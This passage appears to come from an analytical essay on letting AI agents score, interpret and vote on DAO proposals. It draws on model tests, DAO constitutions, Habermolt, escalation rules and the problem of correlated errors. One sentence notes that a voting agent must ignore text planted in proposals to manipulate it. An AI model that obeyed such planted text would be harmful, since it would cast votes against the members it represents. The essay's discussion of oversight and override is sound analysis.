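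"Yes" gets 3,600 + 1,200 + 800 = 5,600 points and "no" gets 5,400, so the agent hires the auditors. If members move five points of weight from security to the treasury, "yes" falls to 5,300 and "no" rises to 5,650, so the agent rejects the same proposal. Few members could explain why security should have a weight of 40 rather than 35.

Adding up the scores also lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a terrible one on another. A plan to seize some members' deposits could score zero for fairness but win because it enriches the treasury, so the mandate would still need an outright ban on touching deposits.

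In one version of the method, members set both the weights and the scores, and the system averages the weights and scores separately before multiplying them. This can approve a proposal that every member opposes. Suppose two members are considering a new software supplier. The first puts 90 points of weight on security and 10 on cost, and thinks the new supplier is slightly less secure than the old one (40 against 50) but much cheaper (90 against 10). The second has the opposite weights and thinks the new supplier is slightly worse on cost (40 against 50) but much more secure (90 against 10). By their own weights and scores, both members prefer the old supplier by 4,600 to 4,500. After averaging, security and cost have equal weight and the new supplier leads by 65 to 30 on each, so it wins by 6,500 to 3,000. This is a numerical form of the discursive dilemma. Jansen and Verdot's simpler version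 avoids it because the DAO fixes the criteria and weights once for all proposals, but some members may not accept the fixed weights.

They propose to introduce the method in three stages. In the first, members score each proposal themselves, with their scores weighted by voting power. The system may discard scores far from the average as possible manipulation, and it publishes a report on how the proposal did on each criterion. The report would give a rejected applicant more to work with than a bare "no". The filter is riskier because it could discard the score of the only member who noticed a security flaw.

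AI agents take over the scoring in the second stage. The system identifies the groups that a proposal affects, such as users or technical experts, and creates one or more agents to represent each group's perspective. Members see the agents' combined recommendation and make the final decision. In the third stage, the agents' result becomes the DAO's decision without that human step. Whoever writes the group descriptions would then have considerable power over the outcome.

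Jansen and Verdot ran a much narrower test. They had three OpenAI models apply the scoring method to 102 past proposals from PowerDAO and compared the models' decisions with the actual votes. They did not test the agents for separate groups or let any model make live decisions.

| Model | Proposals accepted | Agreement with PowerDAO | Accepted against the vote | Rejected against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
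| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 66.7% | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 54.9% | 8 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52.0% | 3 | 46 |

PowerDAO accepted 70 of the proposals, so a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with it 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the models did. GPT-4-mini disagreed with the DAO on 34 proposals. Jansen and Verdot found no statistically significant difference between the two, but their test only shows that both accepted a similar number of proposals.

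The paper makes a case for GPT-5 by weighting a wrongly accepted proposal ten times as heavily as a wrongly rejected one. This gives GPT-5 an error score of 76, compared with 214 for GPT-4-mini, where lower is better. But a program that rejected everything would score 70. GPT-5 did pick up something about the DAO's preferences, but far from enough to let it decide for members. It rejected 29 of the 32 proposals that members rejected, compared with 46 of the 70 they accepted.

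### Constitutions in prose

Many DAOs have a written constitution that a language model could read. It can contain principles, prohibitions, procedures and definitions, and an agent would apply it by finding the relevant passages and reasoning about how they fit a proposal. Prose can express exceptions and purposes that a scoring table omits, but it also leaves much more to interpretation.

The constitution of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) shows how drafters can use examples to narrow a rule's meaning. Its first article forbids changes that infringe users' rights to keep the names they own. Examples follow the rule, including that the DAO may change the price of all names based on transparent criteria such as length. These examples are illustrative and not binding, so an agent would have to learn from them without treating them as further rules or as a complete list.

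MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin (a token designed to keep a steady value) and later renamed itself Sky, went much further in writing down how to interpret its rules. Its founding rulebook, the Atlas, was proposed by rune (2023) in *Maker Atlas Immutable Alignment Artifact* and ratified in March 2023. The Atlas distinguishes the letter of a rule from its spirit, using the example of a company that switches to a harmful pollutant because regulators forgot to list it. The company obeys the letter of the regulations but defeats their purpose. Sky's current version of the Atlas keeps this passage almost unchanged.

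An interpreter who follows the spirit is still bound by the letter, and can disable or replace a faulty rule only through a procedure agreed beforehand. An agent that simply did what it thought the drafters would have wanted would violate the Atlas.

It is also unclear what the spirit requires. The Atlas ties it to "universal alignment", an understanding of how one's actions affect everything else in the light of human values. rune concedes that nobody can define an objective interpretation of this. The 2023 text therefore provides for several voter committees with openly declared biases, which argue and compromise with one another. If one AI agent took over the interpretation, the DAO would lose that competition between viewpoints.

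The constitution proposed in *NEAR House of Stake Constitution* (Hack Humanity, 2026) is shorter and more cautious. It is explicitly not a legal contract, and the legal documents of the House of Stake's foundation take precedence over it. Where the text is ambiguous, readers should choose the interpretation that promotes neutrality, participation, transparency and practical feasibility. These goals can conflict, for example when a longer voting period would let more people take part but delay an urgent repair. A Screening Committee settles disputes in grey areas, and the foundation's directors can refuse to carry out a decision that would be unlawful or do serious harm.

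An agent could not work out its powers from the constitution alone, because a separate mandate defines which decisions are permitted. NEAR Foundation sets that mandate until the House of Stake adopts its own. Until then, an agent that followed the rules faithfully would partly be following the foundation's choices rather than the token holders'.

### What these texts say about AI

An AI could read either constitution, but that alone does not make either one a set of instructions for an AI. The House of Stake constitution never mentions AI. It requires any "automated system" the organisation deploys to be consistent with its governing documents, which would cover an AI agent but also an ordinary vote-counting script.

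The House of Stake's separate statement of values does discuss AI. Hack Humanity (2025), in *House of Stake*, proposed ten values, each with a test question, including "AI-Augmented, Human-Governed". The draft allows AI agents to be core participants in governance if they operate transparently and follow all the values. Under the draft, delegates, committees and AI tools, including a "Delegate Agent", would use the values as one criterion for judging proposals. The draft doesn't rank or weight the values, so an agent would have to decide for itself how much weight to give each one if, for example, it had to choose between attracting large businesses and preventing the concentration of power.

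The drafters were responding to a divided community, though participants in the consultation consistently preferred AI that assists human governance to AI that replaces it. KlausBrave of Hack Humanity later wrote in the forum thread *NEAR House of Stake Constitution* that the ultimate purpose of AI in governance is to serve humans, and that agents could take on more as the plans advance. This statement of intent does not give any agent the authority to make decisions.

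Sky's documents can also cause confusion because they use "Agent" to mean an organisation within the Sky ecosystem. The Atlas Axis' *Agent Launch Atlas Edit Proposal* describes teams working inside these Agents and officials called facilitators who interpret the Atlas for them. An unofficial copy of Sky's *laniakea docs* does describe autonomous software agents and a plan to separate the human-readable Atlas from a machine-readable database. This copy is weaker evidence of what Sky has adopted than the Atlas is, and under the plan someone would have to make sure that the two versions mean the same thing.

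The idea of using a constitution directly as an agent's program comes more from commentators. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider imagines an online community whose members give a bot a readable document containing both exact procedures, such as a voting threshold, and reflections on their values. The bot then works out how to apply the document using whatever tools the platform has. Schneider was partly inspired by the nearly 30,000-word constitution that Anthropic wrote to shape how its Claude models behave.

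### Past decisions

A DAO can also give its agent a record of members' past decisions. The agent might look up the most similar cases, or its developers might train it to predict vote results. This brings in habits and exceptions that nobody thought to write down.

A record of votes alone, though, is hard to learn from. If the lending service has rejected three audits, members may have found them too expensive, distrusted the firms or planned to hire their own engineers. An agent needs the reason before it judges a fourth. Jansen and Verdot point out that DAOs usually publish vote totals without the reasons behind them. The record also reflects the influence of large token holders and proposal authors.

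High agreement with past decisions can also be misleading. Jansen and Verdot cite a study of KlimaDAO in which an AI's recommendations matched about 97% of past human decisions. That figure means little unless we know how often the DAO approved proposals, because an AI that always answers "yes" can score very well in a DAO that rejects almost nothing.

Precedents with reasons are more useful. MakerDAO's *Maker Atlas Immutable Alignment Artifact* states that unforeseen situations will arise, and calls for a list of all settled interpretations with the necessary context. It also requires rules on when an interpretation fills a gap and when it goes too far. Paid delegates must explain each vote, and they lose income if they explain fewer than 95% of them. An agent could check whether the reasons in these explanations apply to a new case.

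Precedents can still conflict with the rules or with each other. The 2023 Atlas itself has two provisions about which text prevails. One puts the Atlas above all competing rules, and the other gives priority to the more detailed "Scopes" because they are generally more up to date. The second provision applies only until a planned upgrade. An agent that retrieved just one of the two passages could follow the wrong rule.

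### The case against one model in charge

Whatever form the mandate takes, a DAO could let a single model interpret it for everyone. Buterin argues against this in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025). His standard is credible neutrality, which means that people can see for themselves that a mechanism doesn't favour anyone in particular. He had proposed four tests for it in 2020, and he thinks a large language model fails them all:

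- No specific people or outcomes in the mechanism: a model acquires many preferences about both during training.
- Open source code and publicly verifiable execution: a developer can publish the numbers that make up a model, but people still can't tell what is hidden in them.
- Simplicity: a model contains billions of these numbers.
- Infrequent change: AI develops so fast that a DAO would have to replace its model every few months.

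Buterin prefers simple, fixed rules under which several AIs compete.

Schneider offers the best reply to Buterin's essay, although not a direct one. A well-written constitution might compensate for the biases in a model's training. Because it is in ordinary language, members without technical skills could understand and change it, which they often can't do with a complicated voting contract. In strictly rule-based systems, people also find ways to obey the rules while violating their spirit. Schneider would still keep some fixed checks, such as letting a large majority of members override the bot.

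This reply is strongest against the demand for simplicity. Members don't need to understand every number in a model to decide whether they like its results, just as they don't need to understand a judge's brain. The reply is weaker on the first test, because the model uses its biased judgment to interpret the sentence meant to correct that bias. A drafter can also correct only the biases that someone has noticed. Schneider shares some of these doubts, calling the conclusion "reluctant" and noting that an agent's output varies even when the prompt doesn't.

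A human committee would also fail some of Buterin's tests, because it consists of specific people and nobody can inspect their reasoning. But its members can disagree in public, and a DAO can replace one without replacing them all. The override that Schneider suggests would give the DAO's members some of the same protection, if enough of them were paying attention. Without an override, Buterin's objection seems decisive for any decision that the mandate doesn't clearly settle.

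### Same constitution, new model

Buterin's fourth test raises a further problem, because replacing the model can change what a constitution means in practice even if nobody edits the text. The ENS constitution, for instance, forbids unfair discrimination between name owners. One model might classify higher fees for short names as unfair, while its replacement might not.

The QOC DAO experiment is the closest thing to a measurement of this effect. Given the same 102 proposals and the same method, GPT-4-mini accepted 76 and GPT-5 accepted 27. The two models must have reached different decisions on at least 49 proposals, or nearly half. Random variation may explain some of this, but hardly such a large shift in one direction. If PowerDAO had put GPT-4-mini in charge and later upgraded to GPT-5, it would have approved far fewer proposals, even though its members had never voted to be stricter.

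Fixed weights don't prevent this, because the model still supplies the scores. In the audit example, the original weights favour "yes" by 200 points. A new model that gave the audit 84 for security instead of 90 would cut that margin by 240 points and reverse the decision.

The text can change at the same time as the model. MakerDAO (2026) puts edits to the Atlas to a weekly vote, and a single package can contain a dozen changes, from new grants to clarifications of how auditors keep records. If an agent's behaviour shifts after a week in which both the Atlas and the model changed, members will struggle to tell which change caused it.

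A DAO could reduce the problem by keeping one version of a model, but it would miss later improvements, and a company that runs the model on its own servers may withdraw it. Alternatively, the DAO could treat a new model as a proposed amendment. Before the switch, both the old and new models would decide a set of settled cases and some invented hard ones, and members would vote on whether to accept the differences. The test would miss any situation nobody thought to include, so the new model would still fill some gaps in ways members had never approved.

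## Agents that vote for one member each

A personal agent has a simpler target than an agent for a whole community. One member can say whether it voted correctly, so it doesn't have to work out a collective preference or interpret a constitution. The DAO counts the agents' votes as it counted members' votes before.

In February 2026, Buterin proposed giving each DAO member an "AI steward". According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critical post on Ethereum's research forum, the steward would learn from a record of the member's actions and vote automatically on their behalf. Buterin wanted to counter voter apathy, make DAOs less dependent on large token holders and simplify governance without central control. The proposal fits his earlier objection to putting one model in charge, because each steward would act for a different person.

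The agent has to learn the member's views, read a proposal and predict how the member would vote. It then either votes or asks the member to decide, and the member can correct it afterwards. For the $200,000 audit, an agent may have learned that its member thinks the DAO spends too much on consultants, but it still has to infer whether that complaint covers code auditors.

### Learning a member's views

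Members who rarely vote most need an agent, but their past actions provide the least evidence of what they want. Someone may have voted only three times in two years and given no reasons for those votes. They may also have sold some tokens, but perhaps only because they needed cash.

Interviewing a member can give an agent information that the record lacks. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Habermolt isn't a DAO, and its results aren't binding. As of the May 2026 report, it had 159 agents and had collected 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations on political, social and ethical questions.

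Each agent chats with its user, asking one question at a time, and saves what seems important in a memory, a plain text document that it takes into every deliberation. There, it uses the memory to write an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. If the user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them in depth on the topic. Otherwise, it runs on a schedule the user sets, looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. Users may be unaware of most of the deliberations their agent takes part in.

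The interviewer's choice of questions strongly influences what it learns. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent who has just answered a question about children's mental health online will lean towards the ban, but the same parent will lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but the same thing could plausibly happen with the audit. A member might respond differently to "How much would you lose if someone hacked the service?" than to "Does the DAO pay outside firms too much?" An agent could ask both questions and show the member its summary before saving it, but it would still choose which questions to ask.

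Low and colleagues also checked whether the agents' own habits were displacing their users' views. They measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", even though almost all of these agents had a substantial memory of their user.

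Different models and longer memories didn't seem to make the agents' opinions more varied. Some users connected agents that they ran themselves, presumably on a variety of models, and these agents' opinions were just as similar (0.747). Agents with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15.

Low and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its own default answer instead of using the information it has about the user. That is plausible, but only 33 of the opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more unusual views. The comparison also measures how varied the opinions are, not how accurately they represent users, and two agents with similar opinions could both be right if their users agree. Still, if this pattern appeared in a DAO, members with separate agents might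 have less separate representation than they think, and their agents might make the same mistakes.

### Reading the proposal and predicting the vote

To predict a vote on the audit, the agent needs the latest version of the proposal, the objections on the forum and the machine instruction that will move the money. It also has to ignore any text planted there to manipulate it. A general-purpose model can fail at simpler tasks. In the forum thread for NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*, a tester reported asking a chat assistant how to create a proposal in the House of Stake. The assistant described how proposals work in general but left out the House of Stake's own procedure. The developers later gave it access to the organisation's documents and a way to search its proposals.

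The agent's prediction should have high fidelity, which means that its choice usually matches the one its member would have made. Habermolt doesn't measure this, because Low and colleagues didn't ask users to write their own opinions separately and compare them with the agents' versions.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment, first published in 2024, that tested predictions against people's choices. It used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs from a list of 67 policies, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred. They also reported their age, sex, location and political orientation. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices, then had the models predict others held back from training.

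One experiment compared language models' predictions of individuals' policy preferences with a crude "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models' predictions tended to be more accurate, so they reflected something about individuals beyond their political camp. But the models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and newer ones need their own tests. Choosing between two policies from an election programme is also a different task from judging a treasury proposal.

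In a DAO, the equivalent of the bundle rule would be to assume that a member agrees with a well-known delegate. A personal agent that predicts the member's views no more accurately than this assumption does adds little to ordinary delegation.

The Brazilian study also found that adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. This is more useful for a survey than for a personal agent, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the total. If ten members would vote "yes" and ten would vote "no", all with the same number of tokens, an agent system that predicts every vote wrongly still gets the total right, but it misrepresents all twenty members.

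The outcome of a vote is a poor test of whether an agent in a DAO represents its member faithfully. Low and colleagues describe work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who define a faithful representative as one that leads the group to the same collective outcome as the person would have. Under token-weighted voting, an agent for a member with few tokens could vote at random and nearly always pass this test, because its vote would rarely change the result.

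A better test would have members vote on a set of proposals while their agents predict those votes without seeing them. The percentage of correct predictions can still mislead, as it can for a whole DAO. If a member votes "yes" on 90 of 100 proposals, always predicting "yes" scores 90% but misses all ten objections. An agent that predicts eight of the objections but wrongly predicts "no" on ten other proposals scores only 88%. Many members would prefer the second agent, because they have little need for help agreeing with everyone else. A test should therefore report how often the agent predicts a member's objections and how accurate it is on contested proposals, where even the winning option has weak support.

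### When to ask the member

No agent will predict every vote correctly, so it needs a rule for escalation, which means referring a decision to the member. A simple rule weighs the cost of a wrong vote against the cost of interrupting someone. The agent should ask if:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of the member's attention

Suppose the member rates the harm of a wrong vote at 20 and the inconvenience of answering a question at 5 on the same scale. If the agent is 70% sure, the expected harm of voting is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it should ask. If it is 80% sure, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it should vote. The threshold is 75%, but it would rise to 95% for a decision where the member rates the harm of a mistake at 100.

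This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. If an overconfident agent claims 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the actual expected loss from each vote is 8. The agent should ask its member before voting, but it overestimates its accuracy and votes without asking. An underconfident agent asks so often that its member stops reading the questions.

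An agent needs to distinguish hard decisions from easy ones, as well as being calibrated on average. Suppose 75 of 100 proposals are routine and 25 are contested, and the agent correctly predicts 90% of the member's votes on the routine ones and 50% on the contested ones, or 80% overall. Each wrong vote counts as a loss of 20, and each question to the member counts as a loss of 5. If the agent claims 80% confidence every time, it is calibrated on average and will vote on everything, and its 20 mistakes add up to a loss of 400. Asking about everything would bring a loss of 500. If the agent can tell the two kinds of proposal apart, it votes on the routine ones and asks about the rest, which reduces the expected loss to 275, with 150 from mistakes and 125 from questions to the member.

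Checking whether an agent is calibrated takes a lot of data. Even if it has made 50 predictions with 80% confidence, the margin of error on its actual accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Most members will never cast that many votes. A developer could combine results from many members, but an agent might then look calibrated overall while being overconfident about the few members with unusual views. A partial remedy is to ask members about a few randomly chosen proposals on which the agent would otherwise have voted, without first showing them its prediction.

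A small holder's wrong vote can matter even if it is unlikely to change the result by itself, because many small holders' agents can make the same mistake, and members may also care what their wallet has publicly supported. If a small holder's agent considered only its vote's effect on the result, it would never ask the member. A DAO could therefore advise members to set the penalty for a wrong vote as if their vote decided the matter.

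Habermolt's developers use a looser kind of escalation. They let the agent judge whether it knows enough to join a deliberation, and instruct it to say that it has no clear position if the user's memory doesn't clearly indicate one. The 36 opinions with the same opening suggest that this self-assessment is unreliable. Low and Duys conclude that agents need to learn to tell when they have a real basis to speak for someone and when they are merely guessing.

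An agent also needs instructions for when its member doesn't answer a question. It could vote on its best guess, which defeats the purpose of asking, or abstain. Abstaining is usually safer, except under optimistic governance, where proposals pass unless members object.

### Correcting mistakes

Habermolt's users can correct an agent by editing its memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site immediately recalculates the collective result. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one.

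Users who don't revise anything may be satisfied, but Low and Duys think it more likely that people don't check an agent when the result won't affect their lives. Members of a DAO might be more careful because they have money at stake. However, they have money at stake in every vote, and most of them still don't take part.

The developers tried to bring people back with a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with the stored memory about the user, picks the action most likely to misrepresent the user and links to a page where the user can change it. This is sensible, but if the memory is wrong, the model will treat an opinion that matches it as safe.

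Low and colleagues recorded only 12 cases in which a user told the agent what was wrong with an opinion, and about half of these followed an email that prompted users to review risky actions. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. Several users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out. One complained that they could not understand what the agent had written in their name.

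The agents' instructions probably contributed to some of this. Habermolt's developers tell an agent to state its user's position in the first sentence, avoid words like "however" and present only one side. They wanted to prevent bland, balanced summaries, but many people have reservations about the positions they hold. In the audit example, the member might support an audit at half the price, and an agent with these instructions could well report them simply as a supporter or an opponent.

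When a user edits an opinion, Habermolt cannot tell whether the agent got it wrong or the user has changed their mind. An error is evidence that the agent misunderstood the user, whereas a change of mind only means that the agent's information is out of date. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is.

Correcting an agent's memory affects only its future contributions. If the agent has made the same mistake in 30 earlier deliberations, the user has to find and fix each instance. In a DAO the problem would be worse, because the member can't edit a payment the treasury has already made.

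### Agents that look for agreement

A personal agent can also take part in the discussion before a vote. In Habermolt, each agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent then ranks all the statements according to its user's values.

The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, such as A over B and B over C, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if, against every rival, its strongest chain is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. For the treasury plans, the method would choose plan A, because C's 60 to 40 win over A is the narrowest in the cycle. But plan C would win if someone withdrew plan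 B, a drawback that Arrow's theorem would lead one to expect.

Deliberations on Habermolt have no rounds, and agents can propose new statements at any time. When an agent proposes one, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents consider it. Low and colleagues regard the middle as an unbiased starting point. It may be, but a DAO that did this would be counting a preference about a proposal that neither the member nor the agent had read.

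The winning statements were often bland. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, which favours statements that nobody objects to. To find out how much this matters, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges. They rated how specific each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something like a drafted law. They also judged how often each agent's user would prefer it to a baseline statement, which a single model had written after reading all the opinions. These are three of the ten methods:

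| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to baseline (Claude judge) | Specificity (GPT judge) | Specificity (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents and ranking | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Single model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representing everyone trades off against offering something a policymaker could use. The GPT judge's ratings clearly support this. The Claude judge, however, rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's own, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. No users rated the statements. The comparison is also less even because Habermolt's agents had spent weeks writing and ranking statements, while the other methods had no such period.

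The ranking isn't the only cause of the blandness, since the baseline statements were slightly vaguer. Telling the model to be specific made a large difference. A score of about 2 corresponds to a statement such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". In the lending service, the equivalent might be "The DAO should take security seriously", which would give no guidance on whether to pay the auditors.

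Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms. In a DAO, the rewritten version would need another vote, because an agent that supported taking security seriously hasn't agreed to spend $200,000, and neither has its member.

### NEAR's plans for an AI delegate

NEAR is one of the few blockchain projects to have published a schedule for introducing AI voters. House of Stake (2025) listed autonomous voting as a possible feature of an assistant it was exploring. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* then described a much larger programme, in which agents would gain autonomy as they became better at representing people.

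Under the draft, a member would start with an agent that represents a common point of view in the community and adapt it into a "digital twin" with its own private memory. The member could give the twin more authority on some issues than on others, describing the issues in ordinary language. After each proposal, the member would rate how well the twin had represented them. These features are sensible for a personal agent and cover most of the steps from learning a member's views to accepting correction.

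Readers found the draft overwhelming, so the final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, reduced it to three products. A dashboard that evaluates proposals would arrive in the last quarter of 2025, an AI delegate in the first quarter of 2026 and a "manager agent" in the second. The manager agent would add and remove members of groups such as committees but would not make the groups' decisions itself.

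In the final plan, the delegate would at first vote according to the dashboard's evaluations, which check whether a proposal is clear and complete and whether it fits NEAR's mission, values and strategic priorities. It would not really be a personal agent, because two members with opposite views on spending would get the same vote from it. The plan lists personal versions, ratings and a way to monitor the delegate's reasoning only as possible upgrades. One commenter thought it was too early to give an agent much voting power and recommended limiting how much members could delegate to it.

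The dashboard came out as an alpha release in late 2025. Its features are all advisory: it summarises proposals and replies, answers questions, screens drafts and points out substantive revisions. The developers also planned to include a preview of the delegate by the end of the year, but after reviewing the feedback they stopped adding features so they could improve the existing ones.

The plans for 2026 don't mention an AI delegate. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* has other priorities for each quarter, such as making it easier to lock tokens and improving the experience of delegates in general. The House of Stake's programme for April to December 2026 covers budgets, committee members and a faster process for proposals. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership*, from around the end of 2025, describes the organisation as "actively developing verifiable AI delegates",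 but this doesn't show that any were in use. NEAR's published updates therefore document a working adviser but no AI delegate with voting power, though they don't rule out an unannounced experiment or a later release.

It is also unclear how many members would use such an agent. House of Stake reported that by 23 March 2026, only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked NEAR tokens had delegated their votes. The organisation concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. But these are probably its most committed members, and an agent is meant for people who don't have time to take part. Some of the 286 who kept their votes might also accept an agent that follows their instructions, even if they don't want a human delegate with opinions of their own. The roadmap predicts that AI delegates will take years to hold most of the voting power, if they ever do.

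### Prediction and authority

Even if an agent could predict a member's votes perfectly, it wouldn't follow that the agent may cast them. Poll workers won't give a man his wife's ballot just because he knows exactly how she will vote. Low and Duys acknowledge this objection to their own project. They agree that knowing what someone would prefer is a long way from having a mandate to act for them, and that predicting votes does little to make a decision legitimate.

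One reply is that the agent's authority comes from the member's consent and power to revoke it, and that predicting the member's vote well is only a reason to give that consent. DAO members already delegate votes to other people, who don't have to predict anything. A human delegate can vote against a member's wishes and the vote still counts, because the member chose the delegate and can take the votes back.

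This reply answers the objection within limits, but it also rules out some uses of prediction. An agent shouldn't add absent members' predicted votes to a result without their permission, however accurate the predictions are. And a member's permission for an agent to vote on small grants doesn't cover changes to the constitution.

Developers can write limits on a voting agent into the permission itself. HackQuest's *Regent* describes a mandate that a member grants with one signature. It allows the agent only to vote in one DAO, for a limited number of votes and until a date the member chooses. The member can cancel it at any time with a single transaction. These are the developers' own claims about their design, but they show that a member can consent to much less than handing over a wallet key.

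Revocation protects only members who notice that something is wrong, and Habermolt's experience suggests that many won't check. If a member has been silent for two years, it is hard to tell whether they still consent or have forgotten the agent exists. Low and Duys warn that if people never return to revise what their agent does, the agent stops representing them and instead reflects the company that built its model.

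Members who stop paying attention may never revoke their agent's authority to vote, so it is safer for that authority to expire unless they renew it. Turnout would fall as mandates lapsed, but the earlier figure would have included members who weren't really taking part. Renewal would also be a good time to show members a few decisions that the agent could easily have made the other way and ask whether they agree with them.

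A member can authorise an agent to vote on their behalf, but the DAO still needs to decide whether to accept such votes. Other members might accept losing to people who have thought about a proposal, but not to programs that voted without their owners' involvement. A ban would be difficult to enforce because a valid signature doesn't show whether a human chose the vote.

Even with everyone's consent, deliberation may lose some of its value when agents do it. Its supporters value it partly because people change their minds when they have to listen and give reasons, but in Habermolt most of the discussion happens while users are away. Some users may change their views after reading a winning statement, but Low and colleagues can't yet separate that effect from everything else in a user's life. Low and Duys also worry that people who always send an agent could lose the habit of arguing things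 through. They respond that agents should speak for people who would otherwise have no say, not replace those who already take part.

### Returning the vote to humans

BeTrueCore accepts Buterin's diagnosis of low turnout, concentrated power and social pressure, but proposes that people cast their own votes, with cryptography concealing how each person voted. Nobody would see any results until the system revealed them all at 20:00, so voters couldn't copy the majority. AI agents could read information but not vote.

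This avoids the need to predict what a member wants, because the member's own choice goes straight into the count. Hiding the running totals is a reasonable response to herding, and Balietti and colleagues also recommend it. Whether the cryptography can deliver the promised secrecy is a separate question.

The plan does little about the shortage of attention, though. Each participant would make seven decisions a day, which could take an hour or two, while most DAO members don't manage to vote on a few proposals a month. BeTrueCore presents the system as a game, which may attract some people, but there is no evidence of that yet.

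BeTrueCore would also replace token-weighted votes with a score for the quality of each person's ethical judgments over time, checked against accumulated precedents. A newcomer could lose influence by disagreeing with the precedents, even with good reason. The design is partly inspired by a project that claimed to find unusual patterns in random number generators during events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. BeTrueCore acknowledges that the interpretation of those results is contested. The system is still a theoretical design without a working prototype.

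Private voting, the more useful part of the proposal, doesn't depend on any of this. BeTrueCore describes it as an additional layer for when a community needs to hear directly from people, not as a competitor to Buterin's stewards. A personal agent could handle routine proposals and send its member a private ballot when the escalation rule requires it. For the audit, the member would then decide whether an auditor counts as a consultant, without being influenced by the agent's prediction or the running total.

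## What changes when agents cast most of the votes

A personal agent's occasional mistake does little harm to a DAO if other agents make different ones. Once agents cast most of the votes, the result depends on whether their mistakes cancel out, and testing each agent separately won't reveal that.

Suppose 10,000 members with equal votes decide on the $200,000 audit, and 4,800 of them (48%) favour it. Every member uses an agent and nobody corrects it. The table compares two kinds of agents:

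| | Agents with random errors | Agents with one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters misread | 10% (480) | 2% (96) |
| Opponents misread | 10% (520) | 12% (624) |
| Correct votes | 90% | 92.8% |
| Reported "yes" votes | 4,840 (48.4%) | 5,328 (53.3%) |
| Result | Audit fails | Audit passes |

The agents with one-sided errors are more accurate, so a member would be right to choose them over the other agents. But they turn 624 "no" votes into "yes" and only 96 "yes" votes into "no", so the DAO pays for an audit that most members oppose.

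If *p* is the share of members in favour, *a* the error rate for supporters and *b* the error rate for opponents, the agents will on average report a "yes" share of:

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

When the two error rates are equal and below 50%, this figure always lies between the true share and 50%. Random errors therefore make a vote look closer than it is but don't usually change the winner, at least in a large group. If there are only 100 members and 48 are in favour, agents that err at random 10% of the time would produce a majority in favour about a quarter of the time.

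Agents that run on the same model could easily make errors that favour the same side. If the model is biased towards spending on security, its agents may interpret "I'd support an audit at half the price" as support for the audit at full price. Thousands of members could have written something similar, and the agents would tend to misread them all in the same way.

### Mistakes that agents share

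Even a weak tendency to err in the same direction matters in a large group. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of *N* correlated votes is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two votes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. If the directions of agents' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 agents are only about as reliable as 99 independent ones. If those agents err 10% of the time, the reported share would typically be off by about three percentage points, enough to reverse the audit vote. The paper reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97, but these are between repeated answers from one model to the same problem. Personal agents have different information about different members, so their errors should be much less correlated.

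Using models from different companies doesn't make errors independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the overlap.

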